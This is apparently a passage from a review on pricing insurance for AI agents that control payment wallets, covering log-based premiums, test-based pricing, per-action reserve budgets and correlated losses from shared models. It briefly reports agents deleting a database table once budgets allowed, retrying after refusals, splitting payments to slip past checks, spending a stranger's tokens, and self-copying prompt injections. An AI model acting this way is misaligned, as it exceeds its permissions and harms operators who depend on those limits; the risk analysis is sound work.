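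### Pricing from the agent's log

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should not set one price for everyone who uses the same AI product. An action that is harmless in a test environment can be ruinous in a company's live accounts. They therefore price an "episode", which combines one customer, one task and the log of what the agent did. Their method has six steps:

1. **Classify the actions.** Fixed rules sort each entry in the log into a class such as read, write, message, financial or delete.
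2. **Score each action.** The score is α × (a weighted sum of four other ratings). Here α is irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a completed financial transaction and 1 for a permanent deletion. The other ratings are how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it acted, and how clearly the log ties any harm to the agent. Since α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero.
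3. **Score the episode.** The episode's score, *R*, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions, so one dangerous step in a long and harmless log still counts heavily.
4. **Estimate the chance of failure.** The default formula is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)).
5. **Estimate the claim.** This depends on the customer's assets, the deductible, the limit and the strength of the evidence. The average customer in financial operations has $250,000 exposed, compared with $2,000 for one whose agent only reads.
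6. **Add the loading.** With *L* as the claimable loss, the premium is (1 + θ)E[*L*] + λCVaR₉₅. CVaR₉₅, or conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst 5% of losses, and the insurer chooses θ and λ.

The last step applies directly to the $10,000 wallet. If the chance of a total loss is 2%, the insurer pays $10,000 in 2 percentage points of the worst 5% of outcomes and nothing in the other 3, so CVaR₉₅ is $4,000. With θ at 0.05 and λ at 0.3, the premium is $210 + $1,200, or $1,410. Across the full range of uncertainty about that chance, the premium runs from about $350 to $5,100. The formula includes a charge for rare, large losses, but someone still has to supply their probability.

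Xu and colleagues illustrate the whole method with a coding agent that repairs software and then changes a live database. Six of its ten actions only read files and score zero, while the database change scores 0.621. The episode's score is 0.290, which gives a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324.

That is 42% of the amount at stake, for one job. Hardly anyone would pay it when, by the same paper's estimate, an engineer could review the work for $80. The log is more useful here for deciding when to stop the agent. The method also covers that decision, using the same break-even test as for human approval of large payments.

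### What the results prove

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes, charging a flat price for each product missed the correct price by $17,700 on average. Log-based pricing reduced the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while customers in financial operations underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left the simulated market and the flat price rose, an example of adverse selection.

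This result was much easier to achieve in the simulation than it would be in practice. Xu and colleagues gave each episode a hidden probability of failure and used it to generate both the agent's log and the correct loss, so the log closely but imperfectly reflected the answer. The estimated and true risks had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Real logs were far less informative. On 5,000 records of coding agents at work, the raw episode score had an AUC of 0.548. AUC is the chance that the score rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing would score 0.5. A fuller model based on the same kinds of ratings reached 0.637, and a neural network that used the sequence of actions reached 0.676. Failure here meant an unfinished coding task, which may cost a customer nothing.

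The dollar figures attached to real logs come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, using public incidents as a rough guide to scale. No insurer had paid any of these losses. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which is good evidence that the rules are sensible and consistently applied. But the reviewer was checking suggested answers, and rated the reasoning behind the loss a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and "partial" in the rest. Agreement on the labels also doesn't show that the dollar amounts are accurate, since people can agree that a deleted database is worse than a misspelled e-mail without knowing whether it costs $5,000 or $50,000.

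Only 41 of the 1,000 real logs used to test prices fall into the financial profile, and even these came from coding agents. When Xu and colleagues set prices using the other profiles and tested them on these 41 logs, the average error fell from $6,080 to $1,890. The financial profile most resembles an agent with a wallet, but its improvement was the weakest of the four.

The default settings also work poorly for an agent with a wallet. If an agent looks up three records and then sends one routine payment, the formula gives about a 30% chance of failure, using the paper's weights for financial work and middling values for the ratings that need judgement. An operator would quickly switch off an agent that failed that often. Xu and colleagues do say that each field needs its own calibration, but calibrating the formula for payments would require the loss records that insurers lack.

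The finding about review is more useful. On the 1,000 real logs, reviewing the riskiest actions reduced CVaR₉₅ by 72%, to $3,069, while interrupting 18.8% of episodes. Stopping every action of a dangerous type interrupted 25.7% and left a CVaR₉₅ of $5,018. Pricing alone left the tail unchanged, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. Nobody carried out these reviews, so the 72% depends on an assumption about how much of a loss a review prevents. The ranking of the two policies is therefore more believable than the size of the reduction.

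Better information did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and costs in 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. These figures assume no outside capital or reinsurance, which a real insurer would have, but they are still far below surviving 199 years in 200.

An operator should also check what the price includes. Xu and colleagues recommend excluding harm from prompt injection unless the customer followed specified controls on what the agent reads. They estimate that excluding such attacks would reduce claims by 8% across all types of work. But the exclusion could remove most of the cover's value for an agent that pays invoices from strangers.

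### Must an agent have a narrow job?

Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers can price agents only in narrow, fixed roles. Their argument has three premises:

- An insurer needs comparable past episodes to set a price it can defend.
- The more features it takes to describe what an agent might do, the more episodes the insurer needs.
- A fixed role limits the number of features, because it fixes the tasks and permissions, whereas a general-purpose agent has no such limit.

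Insurers don't always need comparable episodes to price a risk. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers were pricing nuclear power with remarkable accuracy, despite having very little loss data. But engineers could examine a reactor's design to study how it might fail, and nobody can yet do this as thoroughly with a large AI model. Xu and colleagues accept that somebody might predict a general-purpose agent's losses, but doubt that an insurer could justify the resulting price to a customer or defend it in a dispute.

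Let *d* be the number of features and Δ the reduction in average squared error from using the log instead of a flat price. A theorem implies that, other things equal, the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to *d*/Δ². Doubling the number of features therefore roughly doubles the episodes needed, and halving Δ roughly quadruples them.

However, the theorem shows only that a certain amount of data is enough, not that less would fail, so it cannot show that general-purpose agents are impossible to price. It also assumes that episodes are independent and come from an unchanging process, which would not hold if agents shared a model or their software were updated. The practical point still holds, because an insurer with 500 logs of invoice payments knows more about the next invoice than one with 500 logs of unrelated tasks.

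Like a spending cap, a fixed role helps only if something outside the agent enforces it. OpenAI's research model had a narrow assignment but still spent a stranger's test tokens. So in practice the agent's permissions, rather than its job description, limit the features.

Owners of general-purpose agents can use wallet limits to make them easier to insure, at least for first-party cover. An agent might write reports, book flights and pay suppliers, but its wallet can restrict it to 20 approved recipients and $500 a day. The insurer can describe every possible payment with a few features, such as the amount, the recipient and whether the agent has paid that recipient before, and can check them on the blockchain afterwards. The wallet's rules therefore create a boundary that a claims adjuster can verify, which Xu and colleagues argue is missing when a broad agent's behaviour is merely compressed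 into a few features.

The breadth of an agent's work would still affect the price. An agent that reads the whole internet encounters more fraudulent text than one that reads only invoices, and an insurer can't tell from the wallet's rules how often the agent will be fooled. Breadth is a bigger concern for liability cover, because a general-purpose agent can harm people without using its wallet. An insurer could therefore reasonably sell limited theft cover for a general-purpose agent at a high price but refuse to cover its liabilities.

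### Pricing from tests and usage

Trout and colleagues would replace missing claims with tests of the agent itself. They suggest a formula along these lines:

premium = severity × probability × usage × safeguards × sector × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin)

Tests under normal working conditions estimate the probability of a failure. Red teaming, in which testers attack the system, shows how bad a failure could be. The remaining factors adjust for the quality of the safeguards, the type of business, and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once.

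Suppose an agent makes 20,000 payments a year, tests suggest that one in 10,000 goes wrong, and each error costs $400 on average. The expected loss is $800. A 25% discount for good safeguards, increases of 20% for the sector and 30% for accumulation, and a 10% profit margin bring the premium to $1,040. Because the formula multiplies these figures, the premium is wrong by the same proportion as the estimated error rate. If one payment in 2,000 actually goes wrong, the premium should be $5,200.

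To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At ten cents a run, that costs $3,000, nearly three times the premium. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating tests regularly, for example every quarter, which would cost $12,000 a year.

A developer could spread that cost over thousands of customers, but the results would describe the product, not how each customer uses it. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the simulated attacks behind ElevenLabs' policy are based on documented failures of real AI systems, and that the company powers more than three million voice agents. Agents with the same test result can differ in the data they can access and the promises they can make to callers. An insurer could use the developer's tests to set a base rate, then run a few hundred cheaper tests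 on each operator's permissions and approval rules.

Usage is easier to measure than the probability of a loss. Trout and colleagues suggest counting requests to the AI model or the amount of text it processes, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much work its agents do. By their estimate, reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are noisy and cover many different kinds of events. A customer's usage can also change abruptly. A company that moves from a trial of 500 payments a month to 50,000 has a very different exposure, even if its revenue and its agent stay the same.

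For a wallet, the number and value of payments are better measures of exposure than the amount of text the agent processes. An agent might process a long contract before making one $5 payment, or send $5,000 after reading a single line. The insurer can also read blockchain payments itself, as long as the operator discloses every address the agent uses.

Car insurance already has a product priced by both usage and software. In January 2026, the insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla drivers about 50% off each mile driven with the Full Self-Driving system switched on, starting in Arizona, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). Data from the car show whether the person or the software was driving. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the insurer's model also accounts for the software version.

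An insurer could likewise charge one rate for payments a person approves and another for payments an agent makes alone. But Lemonade already had a well-established price for human driving and only had to estimate how the software compared. Insurers have no equivalent base rate for payments by agents. Lemonade also tells customers that prices will go down as the software improves, but an update could make the software worse.

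### Charging each action against a budget

A wallet's cap applies equally to every dollar, although a refund to a known customer is much less dangerous than a transfer to a stranger. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes setting a separate charge for each action before it happens. The operator starts with a budget of reserve units. When the agent proposes an action, software calculates how much reserve it needs. If enough of the budget remains, the action goes ahead and uses up that amount. Otherwise the software substitutes something safer, such as a draft for a person to approve.

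The charge depends partly on which of seven classes the action belongs to: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outsiders. Fixed rules classify the action, so the agent cannot get a lower charge by arguing for a different class. A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), presents this pricing method as a replacement for annual liability cover.

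Chen tested the idea on a simulated refund desk with five situations. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the software allowed, with riskier actions counting for more. The losses include a charge for wrongly refusing a customer.

| Reserve budget | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
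| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

Raising the budget from 400 to 1,000 gives the agent about 60% more authority and multiplies the loss almost sixfold. An operator could use such a table to decide where human approval is worth requiring. But the right budget varies between jobs. Releasing half the agent's authority took 289 units at the refund desk and 6,457 in a database task where the agent could delete whole tables, a 22-fold difference.

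Charging for each action separately creates a loophole, because a large payment can be split into small ones. In Chen's test, a $500 refund needed 675 units of reserve and exceeded the budget of 500. The same $500 went out as ten $50 coupons, which needed no reserve because each was small enough to pass freely. Chen closed the loophole by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and checking the whole group before releasing any of it. On a blockchain, an insurer would also have to recognise when one fraudster is using ten addresses.

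The reserve is not a premium, because it doesn't depend on how likely a loss is. In the refund test, it was 1.5 units for every dollar above $50, whether one in ten such refunds is fraudulent or one in 10,000. Chen's system can therefore set how much an agent may risk today, but the insurer still has to estimate how often those risks turn into losses.

Live trials with three models suggest that the choice of model affects that estimate. When the budget was small, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. When the budget was large enough to allow deleting a database table, two OpenAI models deleted it in all five of their runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Five runs are too few to justify a discount for DeepSeek's customers. Chen also measured how persistently the models tried again after a refusal, and their ranking changed between tasks, so an insurer should be wary of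 giving any model a single safety rating.

### Do test scores predict money lost?

An insurer that relies on tests assumes that agents with better scores lose less money, but research on financial agents gives some reasons to doubt this. *StockBench* (2025) found that success on written finance questions does not necessarily mean an agent will trade profitably. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that returns also depend on how well an agent carries out its trades and how much it stakes on each. An agent that predicts prices well can still lose heavily by betting too much on one trade.

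An insurer that tested each model only once could easily give the discount to the wrong one, because results can vary widely between runs of the same model. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) had four Claude models build forecasting systems. With a detailed recipe to follow, the models showed no statistically significant difference, and in most of the experiments, runs of the same model differed more than the models did from each other. Some agents trusted their results from a short practice period over a fuller check, reversed their predictions, and lost the virtual money they had staked.

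A wallet insurer would not normally cover trading losses, so these studies are only indirect evidence. A more direct concern is that most scores count errors without weighing them by the size of the loss. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks for failing to measure how much answer quality varies and how prone a model is to catastrophic errors. Suppose two agents each make 10,000 payments and get ten wrong, so both are 99.9% accurate. One overpays by $20 all ten times and loses $200. The other overpays by $20 nine times and sends $10,000 to a stranger once, losing $10,180.

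Some researchers use a conversion factor to estimate losses on a company's balance sheet from losses on benchmark tasks. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, uses a factor of 3.35 and varies it only between 3.00 and 3.70. This is a reasonable way to study how a market might behave, but an insurer that set premiums this way would be guessing. If the true factor were 10, it would charge about a third of what it needed.

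A test designed for pricing should measure dollars lost per dollar handled and report the largest loss separately from the average. It should give the agent the same spending limits and approval rules it will have in use. The insurer would still need to check the results against real losses, which it could do by starting with small policies and comparing each claim with the test predictions. Even 20 claims would show whether the predictions were wrong by a factor of ten.

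### When the model changes during the policy

Claims data may arrive too late to be useful. Trout and colleagues note that it can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, while the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. By the time the data arrives, many of the insured agents will be running on different models.

Credibility theory is a standard actuarial method for combining a customer's own record with other evidence. The estimated rate is (1 − *Z*) × the group's rate + *Z* × the customer's rate, where *Z*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the insurer gives to the customer's own history. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) estimates *Z* together with how quickly older years become less relevant. On ten years of data from 96 commercial motor insurers, this reduced prediction error by 25% compared with a standard method.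 If old data are a poor guide to the risk of insuring lorries, they will be a much worse guide to the risk of insuring AI agents.

For example, suppose an insurer estimates from tests that a type of agent has a 2% yearly risk of loss, and one operator has had no losses for a year. With *Z* at 0.2, the operator's estimated rate is 1.6%. If the operator then switches to a new model, the insurer might reduce *Z* to 0.05, because the clean record is mostly evidence about the old model. The estimate would then rise to 1.9%, even though the operator has done nothing wrong.

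Old data lose relevance quickly, which also limits how much an insurer can ever learn. Suppose it follows 1,000 similar agents indefinitely, and each observation loses half its weight every four months, in line with the pace Trout and colleagues describe. Its records would never be worth more than about 960 agent-years of current data. If the true loss rate were 1%, the insurer could not narrow its estimate much further than 0.5% to 1.9%. A new competitor could catch up within about a year, which weakens the usual reward for insuring a new risk first.

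An update can also make a policy's price wrong partway through its term. Suppose a one-year policy covers $10,000 and is priced on a 1% risk of total loss, which comes to $100 before loading. If a new model raises the yearly risk to 3% after four months, the expected loss for the whole term becomes $233. If it lowers the risk to 0.3%, the expected loss is $53, and the operator has a good reason to look for a cheaper insurer.

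Xu and colleagues recommend stating in the policy whether it covers losses under a new version of the model, and reassessing the risk after a major upgrade. Many agents use models that run on a developer's servers, so the operator may not control when the model changes and may not notice a small change. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could tell insurers which versions their customers are using, presumably with the customers' consent.

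Temporarily lowering the wallet's cap while a new version is tested would do less harm than refusing to cover that version or requiring the operator to keep the old one. Refusal would leave the operator uninsured just when its risk is least certain, and keeping the old version could be worse if the new one fixes a security flaw. If the cap falls from $10,000 to $2,000 for a month of testing, the expected loss for that month is about $33 even at a 20% yearly risk, compared with $167 at the full cap. The lower cap limits the insurer's loss if it has misjudged the new model, and the operator can keep paying its smaller bills.

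## Correlated loss: when many wallets depend on the same model

When a developer updates an AI model, every agent that runs on it may change on the same day. An insurer could price each wallet's risk correctly and still go bankrupt if thousands of them failed together.

### What pooling can and cannot do

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 wallets of $10,000 each, and every wallet has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $1 million. Even the worst year in 200, the usual test of an insurer's solvency, costs only about $1.26 million, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out across so many wallets.

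Adding a flaw that has a 1% yearly chance of emptying half the wallets at once raises the average yearly cost by half, to about $1.5 million, and the one-in-200-year loss forty-fold, to about $50 million.

The insurer needs capital to pay that year's claims above the expected amount. The table shows how much capital per wallet the insurer needs as it grows.

| Wallets insured | Capital per wallet, independent losses only | Capital per wallet, with the shared flaw |
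|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300 | $4,850 |
| 10,000 | $26 | $4,900 |
| 1 million | $3 | $4,900 |

Suppose investors want a 10% annual return on the capital they put at risk. With 10,000 wallets and no shared flaw, the premium is $100 for expected claims plus $2.60 for capital, or about $103 before costs. With a shared flaw, it is $150 for expected claims plus $490 for capital, or $640. That is 6.4% of the balance, eight times the top of the published range for bitcoin vaults.

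The solvency test can also miss the flaw. If the flaw's yearly chance were 0.4% instead of 1%, the one-in-200-year loss would be only about $1.3 million, because a disaster expected once in 250 years falls outside the test. The worst 0.5% of years would still cost about $41 million on average. Insurers don't have the data to tell 0.4% from 1%, so they should look at that average as well.

### The variance that remains

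Pricing from an agent's log does not remove this problem, however accurate the prices are. Xu and colleagues show why with a simple model of the loss on policy *i*:

*Yᵢ* = (1 − *Z*) × *Iᵢ* + *Z* × *Sᵢ*

Here *Iᵢ* is the loss in an ordinary year and *Sᵢ* is the loss in a year with a common shock. *Z* is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, and it takes the same value for every policy. As the insurer adds policies, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

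*q*(1 − *q*) × (E[*S*] − E[*I*])²

The number of policies does not appear in this expression, so selling more of them cannot reduce it. In the example, *q* is 0.01 and E[*I*] is $100. E[*S*] is $5,050 because half the wallets lose everything and the rest keep their usual 1% risk. The standard deviation of the average loss therefore never falls below about $493 per wallet. Without the flaw, it would be about $10 with 10,000 wallets and $1 with a million.

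As with a single wallet, halving the size of the possible loss lowers the standard deviation more than halving the chance of that loss does. An insurer therefore gains more from spreading its customers across different software, so that one flaw affects fewer wallets, than from a similar improvement in one product's safety.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches the same result with another measure. It simulates groups of up to 2,048 agents with a 3% chance of a common shock, and counts the harm from that shock as 1. The expected loss is 0.18, but the average of the worst 5% of outcomes levels off at about 0.75 as the group grows. The simulation confirms the algebra but provides no evidence of how often such shocks happen.

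### What agents' wallets have in common

Awiszus and colleagues distinguish between a weakness that many firms share and contagion, in which one firm's loss causes another's. They also note that cyber losses have no simple geographic boundary. A home insurer can limit how many houses it covers on one flood plain, but a model's users may be anywhere.

The most obvious shared weakness is the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which developers build their agents. One update can change every agent built on it. Trout and colleagues cite a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, after users found the model sycophantic. A payment agent that became more agreeable might approve more false invoices.

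Agents built on different models may still share wallet software, a cloud provider or a popular plug-in. Researchers found one vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could expose customers' data. A thief who took control of a plug-in that looked up suppliers' payment addresses could do similarly widespread damage, because each agent using it would receive the thief's address from a trusted source.

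An attacker can also reuse one message against many agents. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to the next, which Awiszus and colleagues would call contagion. According to Trout and colleagues, such attacks have so far only been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

Trout and colleagues think the way companies build agents offers some protection. Model providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers also fix flaws quickly. But a backup model helps mainly during outages, when an agent has to keep paying its bills. It helps much less with theft, because the operator may not notice anything wrong until the money is gone.

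### How concentrated the models are

Trout and colleagues' claim that three providers account for over 80% of deployments comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The report puts Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, for a total of 88%. According to a footnote, these shares approximate how much companies spend on models, so they do not measure numbers of deployments. One company that spends $10 million on coding agents counts as much as 10,000 operators that spend $1,000 each.

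The estimates draw on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers. Menlo has also invested heavily in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

Other counts also show a concentrated market but differ on which provider leads it. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025), from a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, gives OpenAI 55%, Google 13% and Anthropic 7%, or about 76% together. It is also unclear whether concentration is rising. Langfuse found that other providers' share rose from 10% to 24% in a year. But Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the three leaders at 77%, so their combined share had risen by 11 points by the December report.

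The largest provider's share matters more to an insurer than the total for all three, because a flaw at one company may not affect the others. That share is 40% on Menlo's figures and 55% on Langfuse's, so a single flaw could plausibly reach half the wallets in the example, though it would rarely empty every wallet it reached. Spending shares can understate the reach of a flaw, because many companies use several providers. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 78% of the chief information officers surveyed were using OpenAI's models in production. None of these sources counts agents that hold assets.

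### Custodians that share signing software

Custodians can also share a supplier. The web page that deceived Bybit's signers belonged to Safe, whose wallet software many others use. Suppose an insurer covers 20 custodians for $75 million each, and all use the same signing software. A flaw in that software could cost the insurer $1.5 billion, 15 times the total balance of the 10,000 agents' wallets.

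The insurer can identify this risk in advance, however, by asking each of the 20 custodians which signing software it uses. It can then decline to insure the next customer of the same supplier. It won't spend that much time on an operator with a $10,000 wallet, and that operator may not know which version of a model the agent is running today.

Staff also slow down a mass theft from cold storage. A thief who controls the shared software has to wait for each custodian's signers to approve a transaction, and the first theft alerts the other custodians. Agents can sign without staff, so a message that tricks one agent could trick thousands within minutes.

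### Limits and exclusions

The insurer needs a limit on its total payments for one event, and perhaps another on its total payments in a year. The $10,000 limit on each policy in the example does not protect the insurer from the $50 million loss, which comes from 5,000 claims that are each within that limit. An event limit of $10 million would reduce the premium from $640 to about $200, but if the flaw struck, each victim would receive only $2,000 of the $10,000 lost.

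A spending cap could save the insurer the same amount and leave its customers with smaller losses. If each wallet could send no more than $2,000 a day, and the developer fixed the flaw within a day, thieves could take $10 million instead of $50 million. The insurer would again pay $10 million, but the customers would keep the other $40 million. The cap would not help if the flaw were in the software that enforces it.

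Event limits can also lead to disputes about what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose a trick empties 3,000 wallets in March, the developer's repair fails, and the same trick empties 2,000 more in April. The insurer would want to treat these losses as one event, while its customers would want them treated as two. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what links such losses, such as a single faulty dataset.

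Another option is to limit how many insured wallets depend on any one product. Suppose the single flaw that can empty half the wallets is replaced by five independent flaws, each with a 1% yearly chance of emptying a different tenth. The expected loss is the same, but the capital needed falls from $4,900 to about $950 a wallet, and the premium falls from $640 to about $245.

The five products have to run on different models, though. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns insurers that use AI in their own calculations that buying from several vendors does not spread the risk of a model the vendors share. The same is true of wallets, so an underwriter has to check which model each product uses, not just who sells it.

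Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach for now is to exclude losses caused by failures of an upstream model, including hallucinations, outages and defects. This protects the insurer, but it could remove most of an agent's cover, because nearly every mistaken payment involves the model. If an agent pays a false invoice, the insurer can blame the model while the operator blames the developer's instructions.

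To settle the question, an investigator might have to rerun the agent's prompts on the bare model and check the data and instructions that the developer added. That could easily cost more than a $10,000 claim. The operator could try to recover the money from the model provider, but vendors' contracts usually cap their liability. CSIS adds that OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance.

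### Reinsurers, bond investors and mutuals

An insurer can pass the shared loss to a reinsurer. In the example, paying everything above $1.5 million would cost a reinsurer an average of about $490,000 a year. If it charged three times that amount, or $147 a wallet, each wallet's full premium would be about $250 instead of $640. The reinsurer can charge less than the insurer's own capital would cost because it also covers storms and earthquakes, which are unlikely to cause large losses in the same year as the flaw.

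CSIS argues that the failure of one model could cause thousands of losses at once and defeat this kind of pooling. The argument is strongest when a reinsurer covers many insurers whose customers use the same model. Ten portfolios like the one in the example would cost that reinsurer about $500 million in one year. A large reinsurer could survive that, provided it knew the portfolios overlapped. Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks which agents depend on which providers.

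Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up the full amount in advance and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Leung and colleagues explain that none exist for failures of AI models because nobody has agreed on a trigger. A model could go offline without costing policyholders much, or cause heavy losses while still running.

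Wallets might allow a better trigger for the bond, since anyone can see how much leaves the addresses on a registered list in a day. But a blockchain does not show whether a transfer was a theft or an ordinary payment, so someone would need to verify the losses.

*Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) shows that pooling losses can lower members' risk of ruin even when a common shock hits all of them, at least if the shock takes a particular form. The benefit comes from sharing their separate losses, and members must still cover the common loss themselves. If the 10,000 wallet owners formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and the flaw emptied half the wallets, the other 5,000 would each have to pay about $10,000, everything in their wallets.

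Trout and colleagues instead propose a mutual insurer owned by the companies that develop frontier models, based on the one that insures US nuclear power stations. These companies have more money than wallet owners and can do more to prevent the flaw. Each would also have a reason to inspect the others, because it would pay for their failures.

### The $50 billion threshold

Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that. The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb, and they write in their summary that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private capacity. Thieves would have to empty five million wallets holding $10,000 each to reach $50 billion.

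Other researchers doubt that the market can handle even much smaller shared losses. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across the customers of many insurers, and argue that customers would not accept a premium high enough to pay for the worst case. CSIS says that no insurer has yet priced the risk credibly, and that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

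Trout and colleagues, by contrast, judge that accumulation risk is low for now, or manageable through exclusions. Much of the disagreement is about what "manageable" means. An exclusion protects the insurer by leaving the loss with the customer, so the market can look stable while the shared risk remains uninsured.

For losses above the private limit, Trout and colleagues propose a government role modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers US nuclear accidents in three layers. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays up to about $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. They report that the scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue. The federal programme for terrorism insurance, by contrast, is a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

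CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI but introduce it in stages. Leung and colleagues compare six remedies and expect a public backstop to come last, because no large shared loss has yet forced governments to act. Trout and colleagues think waiting is a mistake, because insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, which halted major construction projects.

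The case for using public money to cover losses is weaker for agents' wallets than for harm to bystanders, because owners choose how much to put in a wallet. A public guarantee would encourage them to hold larger balances. Bystanders who lose access to a hospital or a power supply because an AI model failed did not choose their exposure.

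## Can insurers act as safety regulators?

A public guarantee would pay for wallet owners' losses without checking what they had done to prevent them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds of this kind, such as the US oil spill fund. Most of that fund's money comes from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. A private insurer could charge the careless company more or refuse to cover it, so some legal scholars think insurers can do much of a safety regulator's job.

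### The argument and the objection

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as safety regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they argue that insurers often know more than government agencies about what causes losses. Insurers also have more reason to judge risks accurately, because they lose money when they don't. An agency usually has to decide whether everybody must take a precaution, while an insurer can offer a discount to customers who take it, and those who can do so cheaply will.

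The argument depends on five premises:

- Insurers can observe how careful a customer is.
- They reward care with lower prices or better terms.
- Customers respond by taking more care.
- The losses that insurers pay for track the harm to everyone.
- Competition between insurers does not erode their standards.

Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers require precautions, but point out that insurance also creates moral hazard. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) summarises the sceptics' view that the precautions are a superficial fix for a problem that insurance created.

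Suppose an uninsured operator reviews its agent's payments and expects to lose $10,000 a year. Once insured, it stops the reviews, and expected losses rise to $15,000. The insurer then requires the operator to review large payments, which lowers expected losses to $12,000. The insurer's rule prevents $3,000 of expected losses a year, but they are still $2,000 higher than they would be without insurance.

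Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer's conditions bring losses below the original $10,000. Trout thinks this is most likely when a company was already taking too little care. The company may be racing competitors, underestimating the risk of a rare disaster, or too poor to pay for all the harm it could cause.

### Can insurers observe and reward care?

Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how insurers learn about their customers from long application forms, past claims and site visits. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium if the owner installs Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car.

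An insurer can easily verify that a car has a transmitter, but computer security is harder to check. Although cyber policies increasingly require preventive measures, the 2025 paper *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* treats security as only partly observable and describes moral hazard as a result.

Inspection also has to be worth its cost. Trout finds that insurers work harder to prevent losses under one large policy than under many small ones with the same total limit. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. An agent's wallet is far smaller. Even the $640 annual premium calculated earlier for a $10,000 wallet exposed to a shared flaw would not cover the cost of having an engineer study each operator.

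An insurer could afford to study the wallet software, though. If 10,000 customers use the same product, $50 from each pays for a $500,000 evaluation. A spending cap in a smart contract is also easier to check than most security measures, because anyone can read the contract's code on the blockchain. The first premise is therefore more plausible for the limits on an agent's wallet than for the agent's judgement or its operator's diligence.

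An insurer that cannot price a precaution accurately can still make it a condition of cover. It can also charge for activity, and Trout argues that even crude premiums discourage some risky activity by making it more expensive. For example, a charge of one cent per payment would give an operator a reason to have its agent make fewer payments, but not to check them more carefully.

### Do customers take more care?

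The best evidence that customers respond comes from car insurance. Trout cites a study of US drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up then became 30% safer. Only that improvement is an effect of the monitoring, since these drivers would have had fewer accidents than others even without it.

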